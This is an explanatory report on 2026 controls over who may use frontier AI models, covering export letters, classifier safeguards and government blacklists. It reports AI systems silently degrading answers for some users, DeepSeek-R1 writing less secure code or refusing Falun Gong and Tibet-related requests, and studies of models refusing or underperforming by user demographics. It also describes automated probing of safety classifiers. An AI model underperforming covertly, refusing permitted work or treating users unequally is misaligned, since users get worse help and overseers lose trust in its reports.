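The legal basis for the June letters is doubtful. Commerce cited two export-control authorities. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets its export-control bureau, BIS, require a licence when goods or technology might reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

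The regulation fits one part of the government's concern, that a foreign intelligence service would want a model that finds unknown software flaws. Mayer Brown accepts that this concern has a factual basis. But the regulation's grounds do not account for why a lawyer in Canada needed a licence. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to apply those grounds to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

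Another question is whether it counts as an export when a user in Toronto sends a question to a model in the United States. Export rules cover goods, software and technology that leave the country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. If an engineer in California shows a French colleague the design of a controlled chip, the law treats this as sending the design to France.

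Someone using a model receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the model stretches the word considerably. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. It also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website after it sent the letters, and companies across the industry had relied on them.

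Commerce could reply that access eventually gives the technology away, since Anthropic has complained that rivals copy its models by distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can laboriously recover the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The comparison is persuasive, though distillation may be the more practical threat, given the millions of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. Still, a fear of mass copying would justify limiting mass use, not requiring a licence for every foreigner who asks a single question.

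Rozenshtein offers the government a more promising argument. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore be an export. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, so to justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, a point the two sides dispute. The letter also restricted the models as a whole, without naming any type of answer or any controlled item that the models might help build.

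The Remote Access Security Act adds to the doubt about BIS's current authority because it would give the agency power over remote access to controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks this power now. This is modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about an existing power, and one chamber's vote cannot settle what an older statute means.

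Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web reports. Legion had a contractual right to use Fable and had built its platform around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export law, and that a law protecting the free flow of "informational materials" across borders should cover the model and its answers. The government lifted the order a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. No ruling on Legion's arguments is publicly known, so the government could use the same legal theory again.

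BIS took a different approach with remote access, filing a public rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly the combined power of 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

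The rule controls the chips in the data centre and does not declare remote use an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the earlier opinions without entirely overturning them. The rule also removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and BIS had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. BIS could have written its June theory about AI models into the rule, but instead removed the existing provision closest to it.

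The two measures treat the Singapore robot start-up from earlier differently. Under the June letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve it because it was a Singapore company, whoever owned it. The November rule depends on the owner. If the start-up's ultimate parent is the Shenzhen company, the computing power the start-up rents from a data centre counts towards the threshold.

Decisions about AI access have spread beyond the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

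### How voluntary the system is

The government denies that it has created a licence. The June order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and the administration has stressed that the framework is voluntary, as HSF Kramer notes. This is accurate as a description of the order, which does not oblige developers to join. A developer that stays out can release a model without breaching it.

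But the disclaimer applies only to that section of the order, and another clause preserves every power agencies already have. Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later. A developer considering whether to decline a request now has to weigh the chance that an export-control letter might follow. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the Anthropic order an implicit threat to every future model. Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI, but Altman's "bad news" message makes clear that a request alone was enough to change the company's plans.

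Government contracts could add to the pressure. Tillipman explains how a voluntary standard can become compulsory without any law that regulates AI developers directly. An agency buying AI might first give higher marks to bidders whose models have gone through the review, and later refuse bids from anyone else. Large contractors would then demand the same of their suppliers, so the requirement could reach an AI developer that never signed a government contract. FedRAMP, the federal security standard for cloud services, similarly began as guidance, became a practical condition of selling to the government, and then became law. Tillipman is forecasting, but the Energy Department already makes contractors pass its "unbiased AI" requirements on to subcontractors at every level.

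The claim that the government approves nothing is weakest when it comes to customers. Anthropic said the government approved the organisations that could use Mythos in June, and the index of withheld records describes partners as "cleared". Companies may have joined the system freely, but their customers did not agree to let officials decide who could get a product early.

### The risk of partisan selection

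Secret selection makes favouritism easy to hide. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, giving it access to the newest models, and exclude the Democratic National Committee. The public might never find out. The think tank also imagines a president who delays one company's model while letting through a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which his family has invested.

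The election example is plausible. Russian hackers broke into the Democratic committee's computers before the 2016 election, so either party could honestly claim to need the best defensive tools. An official could clear one party's committee and never answer the other's. The advantage might be small if the public soon got the same model. The administration approved GPT-5.6 for a broad launch within two weeks of its preview. A head start of that length would probably not decide an election, but one of several months could matter much more.

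No proven case of partisan selection is known. The Center for American Progress presents its examples as hypothetical. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, however, because the same secrecy would hide one. Outsiders have no reasons or criteria to compare, and they don't know which names officials struck from the companies' lists.

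Critics therefore point to the administration's conduct elsewhere. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also publicly celebrated the June export letter. This is good evidence that some senior officials were willing to use a security label against a critic. It is much weaker evidence about how trusted partners were chosen, because the Pentagon is a different department and nothing public connects Hegseth to the selection. The 28 withheld records would show whom officials cleared, but as of early November no court was known to have ruled on whether the government must release them.

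## How an AI service refuses or weakens help

An organisation that never becomes a trusted partner knows that it can't use the model, but a customer with an account may find it harder to tell what the provider is doing. The provider can check who the customer is, guess what each request is for, and then refuse it, pass it to a weaker model or give a worse answer without saying so.

### Checks at sign-up

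A provider can estimate a new customer's country from their internet address, phone number and payment card. A VPN changes the internet address but not the card, so a mismatch between the two is a reason to look more closely, perhaps by asking for a passport.

Providers can use software to keep out anyone on the SDN List by comparing each customer's name with the names on the list. An exact comparison misses people, because a name written in Arabic or Russian often has several English spellings, such as Mohammed and Muhammad. A looser comparison finds those spellings but also stops innocent people with similar names. A date of birth or an identity document can usually show that they aren't the person listed, but they then have to give the provider more personal information.

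Ownership is harder to check. The Singapore robot start-up has a local address, a local bank card and a name that isn't on any list. To find its Shenzhen parent, a provider has to search company records and sometimes trace a chain of holding companies. The provider can ask customers to declare their owners, but customers can lie.

### How classifiers judge a request

Sign-up checks can't show what a customer will do with the model, so providers also screen requests with classifiers, separate AI systems that sort out which requests the main model may answer.

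Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a safety document, describes how the company decides which conversations to block for cybersecurity reasons. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by examining the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe sends anything suspicious to a second language model, trained to recognise attempted cyberattacks. Anthropic combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* notes that this design catches bad requests more reliably than Anthropic's earlier one and costs far less to run.

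The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A user who asks for a summary of a long document could therefore trigger a block because of a paragraph they haven't read.

A classifier has to infer the user's purpose from this text, which is often ambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Someone developing a weapon can make their requests look like that research. Anthropic therefore adds a safety margin and blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

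When Fable launched in June 2026, its classifier flagged biology questions so broadly that "What is protein?" was sent to a weaker model, Understanding AI found. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's own testing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines a false positive as a use that the classifier blocks but is not intended to block. Anthropic intends to block much of virology and drug design, so a virologist working on a vaccine can lose Fable's help without being counted as a false positive. Such researchers can apply to Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists, which gives vetted people and organisations more permissive safeguards.

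### Why most flagged users can be innocent

Even a very accurate classifier can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones if the guilty are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users and the provider needs to stop 1,000 of them. A classifier that catches 99 percent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 990 guilty users and about 100,000 innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
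|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |

The detector flags about 101,000 people, but only 990 of them are targets. So only about 1 percent of its flags are correct, even though it wrongly flags just 0.1 percent of innocent people. In a laboratory test where half the users were targets, 99.9 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. A provider that quoted only the laboratory result would badly mislead people about its service.

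A second check reduces false flags. If it keeps 99 percent of the flagged targets and clears 99 percent of the flagged innocent people, about 980 targets and 1,000 innocent people remain flagged, so roughly half the flags are right. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. When two classifiers process the same conversation, the same words will often cause errors in both, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller.

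Providers also check each request separately, so an innocent person has many chances to be wrongly flagged. If the error rate is 0.1 percent per request and the errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a 63 percent chance of at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In practice, errors are most common for people whose legitimate work resembles forbidden uses, such as security researchers or journalists who cover an armed group.

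Whether 100 wrong flags for each right one is acceptable depends on what the provider does to the flagged users. That error rate may be reasonable when the aim is to hinder a biological weapon and the innocent users only get a somewhat weaker answer. Closing 100,000 accounts would be much harder to justify.

### What happens to a flagged request

When a request to Fable is flagged, Anthropic's apps usually answer with Claude Opus, a less capable model, and notify the user of the switch. API customers get a refusal with a stated category, unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

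How much the user loses depends on the task. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 completed 82.7 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line programming tasks. Fable completed 84.3 percent, even though its safeguards switched it to Opus in about a fifth of the attempts. On the hardest tasks in FrontierCode, another programming test, Fable scored 29.3 percent and Opus scored 13.4 percent.

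Anthropic stores all Fable conversations for up to 30 days, and those it flags for policy violations for up to two years, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model because of these storage rules.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable on 9 June 2026, three days before the government letter that led it to take the model offline. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed three areas covered by the new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised to tell users whenever Opus handled a request in these areas instead of Fable.

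The system card disclosed a fourth area that the announcement left out. It covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The examples were building systems for a model's initial training, connecting many machines to train one model, and designing AI chips. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, reproduces the original.

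For these requests, Anthropic would make Fable less effective at the task without notifying the user, rather than fall back to another model. It named three possible methods. It could alter the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction the user never sees. It could use steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Or it could apply a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small number of the model's weights.

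Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The effect on those few customers could still be large. If 0.1 percent of organisations sent all the affected requests, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would be weakening about 30 percent of its answers to them. The share would be lower if they were heavy users, as AI developers probably are. The estimate also doesn't cover how many of the flags would be correct.

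Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical barrier would also stop developers willing to break those terms.

The response was swift and mostly hostile. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought that "secret sabotage" strengthened the case of those who see AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports that Elie Bakouch of the start-up Prime Intellect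 described the hidden changes as lying to the user.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Anthropic could reply that it trusts its own safeguards more than its rivals', but it is not a neutral judge of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disagreed with Howard in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He considered it legitimate for Anthropic to keep others from using its model to develop frontier models, even if part of the motive was competitive, but he called the secrecy a serious mistake.

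Anthropic backed down on the secrecy late on 10 June, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. Starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic used the hidden version of the safeguards for somewhere between a day and a few days. The revised system card refers to the version "we launched" and says that Anthropic has since replaced it. Press accounts disagree about this period. The Decoder wrote that Anthropic "had planned" to degrade answers, which suggests that it never did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described the original policy as a switch to a less capable model, but the original passage states that Fable would not fall back to a different model.

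The restriction on AI development remains, and by late 2026 Anthropic was handling flagged requests as follows.

| Subject of the request | At launch, 9 June 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | Visible fallback to Opus 5, for fewer requests |
| Copying the model | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | Refusal of attempts to extract the model's reasoning |
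| Frontier AI development | Hidden weakening of the answer | Visible fallback to Opus 5 |

After the reversal, Anthropic also gave a national-security reason that was missing from the original passage. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, a spokesperson said the safeguards stop foreign adversaries from, for example, using Claude to improve their own chips. This matches part of the rule, which now covers some low-level programming for "certain non-standard chips". But the classifier screens requests without regard to the user's nationality, so an American start-up with an unusual chip design could face the same restriction as a Chinese chipmaker.

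### Whether secrecy was worth its cost

Anthropic explained its reasons for secrecy only after abandoning it. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company argued that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it must withstand people probing it. It said a hidden safeguard could be targeted more narrowly and released sooner, with "very few false positives".

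Notifying users when a request is flagged does make safeguards easier to probe. An automated attack can send thousands of versions of a forbidden request, keep the ones that come closest to avoiding a flag and alter those again. Britain's AI Security Institute has published a method of this kind that worked against Anthropic's classifiers, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. With a notice, the attacker knows at once whether an attempt has failed. Without one, the attacker has to judge whether some code is slightly worse than it should be, which is slow and uncertain.

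But the essay also raises the question of why, if secrecy works so well, Anthropic didn't use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic's statement suggests this was because those classifiers were already robust enough to be visible. If so, Anthropic chose secrecy mainly to release the model sooner. That is a weaker justification than needing to hide the safeguard permanently, because Anthropic could have delayed Fable or accepted more false positives, as it did for biology.

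Secrecy may also have hindered the wrong people, because lone researchers would find weakened answers harder to detect than large rivals would. Anthropic had disclosed the policy, so a large rival could look for weakened answers by running the same tasks many times and comparing the results with another model's. One reader of the essay predicted that Chinese developers would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen Fable's full ability has nothing to compare its answers with. That objection is fair, but it applies even more strongly to a lone researcher, who can't afford thousands of tests.

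An innocent user who gets a silently weakened answer doesn't know to rephrase the request, use another model or complain. After the switch to visible fallbacks, one user reported being moved from Fable to Opus while analysing possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. They wrote that the work was so good that they would not have noticed the switch without being told. This is a single anecdote, and it suggests that a fallback can do little harm. But users who can't detect a mild weakening may also miss one that makes the answer wrong, and a hidden flaw in code that people later rely on could do more harm than an open refusal.

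The damage also went beyond the requests that Anthropic flagged. The essay's author talked to friends who work on AI safety, and almost none of them could tell whether their research would trigger the hidden safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use Fable at all. Anthropic also lost the complaints that help it correct a classifier.

Anthropic warned that a visible safeguard needs "a wider net", so it would wrongly flag more requests. Most users should still be better off with a visible one, because they can work around a wrong flag if they know about it.

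Providers can also make probing harder without hiding anything. Anthropic now charges API customers and others for some requests that it blocks before giving any answer, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Someone who sends a million test requests pays far more than a user who is wrongly flagged once, but that user still pays for an answer Fable didn't give. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks through a feedback button, but its help page doesn't promise that anyone will reconsider the individual case.

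### Worse code for Tibet

Some users may get worse help even though nobody at the company decided to weaken it. In November 2025 the American cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike published tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, in which it asked the model for code and varied its description of the customer.

The researchers ran each combination of 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the added wording five times, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. This gave 30,250 tests, or 250 for each version. They scored each answer's security from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Some versions were politically neutral, such as "for a financial institution", while others mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, as Lawfare explains. These included Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China) and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement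 that China has banned).

When given only a coding task, DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for a Western open model. When researchers added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2 percent, according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent, or about eight more faulty answers per hundred.

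VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that the model also refused 45 percent of requests connected with Falun Gong, although its written reasoning contained a plan for a valid answer. Those refusals are better evidence of a political cause than the Tibet figure, since the model had evidently worked out how to do the task. They are also easier for users to deal with than insecure code, which a programmer may install instead of seeking help elsewhere.

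CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage was an unlikely explanation for the insecure code. It suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow the party's values, and that the model may have accidentally learned to link words such as "Uyghur" with bad behaviour, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. This would be an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated tasks. The test results fit this explanation, but confirming it would require evidence of how DeepSeek trained the model.

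A simpler explanation is that the Tibet wording also changed the type of program requested. An industrial control system may need different code from an ordinary program, and that code may have different faults. The right comparison is with an industrial control system in a place that Beijing doesn't consider sensitive.

Chance could also explain part of the gap. If each group had 250 independent answers and there were no real difference between them, a gap as large as the one between 19 and 27.2 percent would still appear about 3 percent of the time. But about six of the 121 versions would pass the usual 5 percent test by luck alone. The five runs of each task are also not fully independent, because a hard task is hard on every run. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because insecure code was especially common with the politically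 sensitive wording.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

CrowdStrike varied whom the code was for, but *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) varied the description of the user. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 biographies of invented users, followed by requests that GPT-3.5's safeguards restrict. The model refused more often when the user was younger, female or Asian-American. It also tended to refuse to argue for a political position that the user was likely to oppose. The American football team a user supported could change how often the model refused about as much as an open statement of political views.

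AI models can also give some users worse help with ordinary questions. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short user biographies before factual questions. The models they tested answered less accurately when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11 percent of questions when the user was described as less educated and not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6 percent when it had no biography.

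OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) varied only the user's name and found much less cause for concern. It found no overall difference in quality between answers to users whose names are associated with different genders or ethnic groups. Where answers did differ, fewer than 1 percent of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. OpenAI was testing its own product, but its result is compatible with those of the other two studies, because a name reveals less about a person than a biography does.

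All three studies used models that are now several generations old, so their figures don't describe current services. The studies do show that a model can treat groups differently without a list of people to restrict. A provider could follow every published rule about access and still give some customers worse help.

### Paired-prompt audits

Outsiders can look for such differences with a paired-prompt audit. An auditor writes two requests that are identical except for one detail about the user or the customer. One might ask for a login page for a Uyghur community centre and the other for a Portuguese one. The auditor sends each request many times, always in a new conversation so that earlier messages can't affect the answer. Graders then score the answers without knowing which request produced them.

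The auditor should also include pairs of prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail, because any change of wording can alter a model's answers. If changing "Portuguese" to "Norwegian" affects the answers as much as changing "Portuguese" to "Uyghur", the audit has found only random variation.

The number of answers needed depends on the size of the difference. If the fault rates in the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

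*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For fault rates of 19 and 27 percent, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.351 / 0.0064, or about 430 answers per group. With 250 answers per group, as in CrowdStrike's design, the chance of detecting that gap is a little under 60 percent.

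An auditor needs far more answers to detect a smaller gap, about 1,600 per group to distinguish 19 percent from 23 percent. The formula also assumes independent answers, so 430 different tasks are much better than 43 tasks repeated ten times. An auditor who compares many groups needs a stricter threshold than 5 percent, or some false alarms are almost certain.

An audit can show that two groups get different answers, but not why. It also tests only the details the auditor puts in the request. A provider may know a customer's nationality from a passport check or their employer from a contract, and a sentence in a prompt doesn't change those records. To test whether a provider uses them, auditors would need real accounts belonging to different kinds of customers, which they couldn't honestly create with invented identities.

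Hidden safeguards like Fable's are even harder to audit, because the auditor has no normal answer for comparison. Only Anthropic can run the same request through Fable with and without the safeguard, whereas anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and repeat CrowdStrike's tests on it.

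## How names get on and off government lists

Outsiders can examine how a government list is made by reading the rules on who may propose a name, how much evidence a decision requires and what a listed party can do about it. They can't test the list the way they can test a public AI model with thousands of prompts, because they can't submit invented companies and see which ones officials restrict.

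### The Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Treasury joins them where appropriate. Commerce chairs the committee. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all its members agree to wait. A majority can add a name, but removing a name or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote.

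To list a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. American courts use the same phrase about police stops, where an officer needs more than a hunch but far less than proof of a crime. If shipping records showed that a trading firm in Dubai had twice sent American sensors to a drone factory, they would probably be enough, even if the firm had an innocent explanation, but a rumour that its director sympathises with the drone maker's government would not be.

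Section 744.11 of BIS's regulations gives some examples, but not a full list, of activities that can get a company listed, such as supporting terrorists or obstructing an official check on where goods ended up. BIS can also treat a company as a risk through no fault of its own, if its government persistently stops American officials from carrying out a check. Without the check, BIS can't tell where the goods went, but the company can do little to fix the problem.

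BIS doesn't have to warn a company before listing it. Federal law exempts export-control decisions from the usual duty to publish a draft for comment, and from the ordinary court review in which people harmed by a decision can argue that it was arbitrary. Companies can still argue in court that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. There is a good case for secrecy before a listing, because a warning would let a smuggler stock up before the restrictions began, but that reason doesn't apply to taking comments afterward.

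The committee can also restrict a company without putting it on the public list, by having BIS send suppliers an is-informed letter. The same factual standard applies. A foreign company might learn of the restriction only when its orders stop arriving.

BIS says entries on the list don't expire, although the committee reviews the list every year. A listed company can also ask to be removed, a right that BIS (2008) first wrote into the regulations in the same rule that widened the grounds for listing. The company sends its reasons to the committee's chair. BIS may remove the company if it has stopped the activity and is unlikely to resume, or if it no longer poses a significant risk. BIS must send a written decision, but its rules don't require it to give reasons, and the company can't appeal within the department.

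The 30-day deadline for a vote seems optimistic. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) criticises long delays and recommends that BIS write a more accurate timeframe into its regulations. But BIS sometimes moves quickly. In October 2025 it listed Arrow China Electronics Trading, a subsidiary of an American electronics distributor, and removed it about a month later. According to BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the committee acted on new information about how the Arrow companies were related and on their promises to improve export compliance.

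### What the unanimity rule does

Suppose Commerce, State and Defense vote to list the Shenzhen company that owns the Singapore robot start-up, while Energy and the Treasury vote against. The majority puts the company on the list. Two years later, the company has sold the division that worried officials, and every agency except Defense wants to remove it, but Defense's objection alone keeps it on the list.

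Even a company with a strong case is much less likely to win a unanimous vote than a majority vote. If the case has an 80 percent chance of persuading each of five agencies, and each decides independently, the company has a 94 percent chance of persuading at least three but only a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of persuading all five. In practice the agencies share intelligence and talk to one another, so their votes are not independent and the difference is probably smaller.

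Any agency that disagrees with the result, including another agency's veto, can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. The committee and the board can both decide without unanimity. The other four agencies could therefore overcome Defense's objection, but only if one of them thought a Shenzhen robot company's case was important enough to take to more senior officials.

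The committee also runs an allow-list of validated end-users, foreign companies that can receive certain American goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to admit a company and only a majority to remove it, the reverse of the rules for the other list. On both lists, disagreement among the agencies tends to leave a company restricted.

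The unanimity rule for removing a company can be defended, because wrongly removing one may put American parts in a missile, while wrongly keeping one loses the company sales. But this argument is stronger for a company with real military ties than for one that officials misjudged, and the rule makes it equally hard for both to get off the list.

If the suspended Affiliates Rule returns, the start-up will share its parent's restrictions unless it can get an exemption. Under a BIS provision for such cases, it could ask the committee to change the parent's entry to exclude it. All the agencies would have to agree, as they must for any change to an entry.

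### The Pentagon's list

The Deputy Secretary of Defense decides which companies go on the 1260H List, and no other department has a vote. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) explains that a company qualifies if it does business in the United States, directly or indirectly, and has sufficient ties to the Chinese military. It can also qualify by contributing to "military-civil fusion", for example through an affiliation with China's industry ministry. The definition also covers a parent that owns at least half of a qualifying company, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026).

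Congress later required the Pentagon to give reasons, which are now public but very short. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives only one reason for listing Tencent, that it is "indirectly affiliated with the PLA", the Chinese army. Tencent cannot tell from this which shareholder, contract or official led to that conclusion.

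The Pentagon listed Autel Robotics because the Chinese government had named it a "Little Giant", a title for promising smaller firms with specialised technology. Autel knows which fact the Pentagon relied on, but can only argue that the title has nothing to do with the military. The Pentagon could list a Shenzhen robot maker with the same title and some American business for the same reason.

The law requires the Pentagon to publish the list every year until the end of 2030, but 17 months passed between the January 2025 list and its replacement in June 2026. The Pentagon published a new list in February 2026 and withdrew it within an hour, according to Cleary Gottlieb. Many of the companies on that list reappeared in June, so the Pentagon had apparently decided to list them at least four months earlier.

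A listed company can email a request for reconsideration, with evidence that the Pentagon lacked a sufficient basis for listing it or that circumstances have changed. The notice sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't specify who will decide.

### Foreign terrorist organizations

The US Secretary of State designates foreign terrorist organizations after consulting the Treasury Secretary and the Attorney General. Under the U.S. Code (2021), the Secretary must make three findings:

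- The group is foreign.
- It engages in terrorism, or retains the capability and intent to do so.
- Its terrorism threatens the security of Americans or US national security, which the statute defines as "the national defense, foreign relations, or economic interests of the United States".

Seven days before publishing a designation, the Secretary of State sends congressional leaders and the relevant committees a classified explanation. Congress doesn't vote on the designation. It can cancel one by passing a law, but the President, whose own Secretary of State made the designation, could veto that law. The group gets no warning, and the Treasury may order banks to freeze its money as soon as Congress has been told, so the group can't empty its accounts before its name becomes public.

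The group has 30 days after the designation is published to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges consider only the record the Secretary compiled and any classified material, which the government can show them without showing the group. A person later prosecuted for supporting the group can't argue in defence that the designation was invalid.

A designation lasts until the Secretary, Congress or a court ends it. After two years the group may petition the Secretary for removal, and the petition must include evidence that circumstances have changed enough to justify it. The Secretary has 180 days to decide, and if the petition fails, the group must wait another two years to try again. This process gives a reformed group a way off the list, but it doesn't help a group that the State Department misjudged from the start, whose only real chance to argue the point was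 the 30-day window.

If five years pass without such a review, the Secretary must carry one out, and no court may examine the result. In one of these five-year reviews, the Department of State considered Hizballah, Boko Haram and three other groups together and concluded that circumstances had not changed enough to remove any of them.

### British bans and the UN list

The British Home Secretary makes two decisions before banning a group. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, the minister must first believe that the group is concerned in terrorism, which includes committing, preparing, promoting or encouraging it. The minister then decides whether to ban it. British governments weigh the scale of the group's activities, the threat to Britain and British people abroad, the group's presence in Britain, and the need to support other countries against terrorism. The Home Secretary can therefore decide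 not to ban a group that meets the legal test, or ban it partly to help an ally.

Both Houses of Parliament must approve the ban. They vote on the Home Secretary's order as a whole and can't amend it, even when it names several groups. In July 2025 a single order covered the protest group Palestine Action, a neo-Nazi network called Maniacs Murder Cult and the Russian Imperial Movement, a white-supremacist organisation. The House of Commons approved it by 385 votes to 26. An MP could not vote to ban the neo-Nazis without also banning Palestine Action, so the majority doesn't show how much support each ban had.

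A British ban has no expiry date. The banned group, or anyone affected by the ban, can ask the Home Secretary to lift it and can appeal a refusal to a special tribunal. Parliament must also approve the order that lifts the ban.

Any UN member state can propose a name for the list of people and groups tied to Islamic State and al-Qaida. A committee of the Security Council's 15 members decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an addition. The proposing state has to explain how the person or group supports either organisation, for example by raising money or recruiting, but it doesn't need a criminal conviction.

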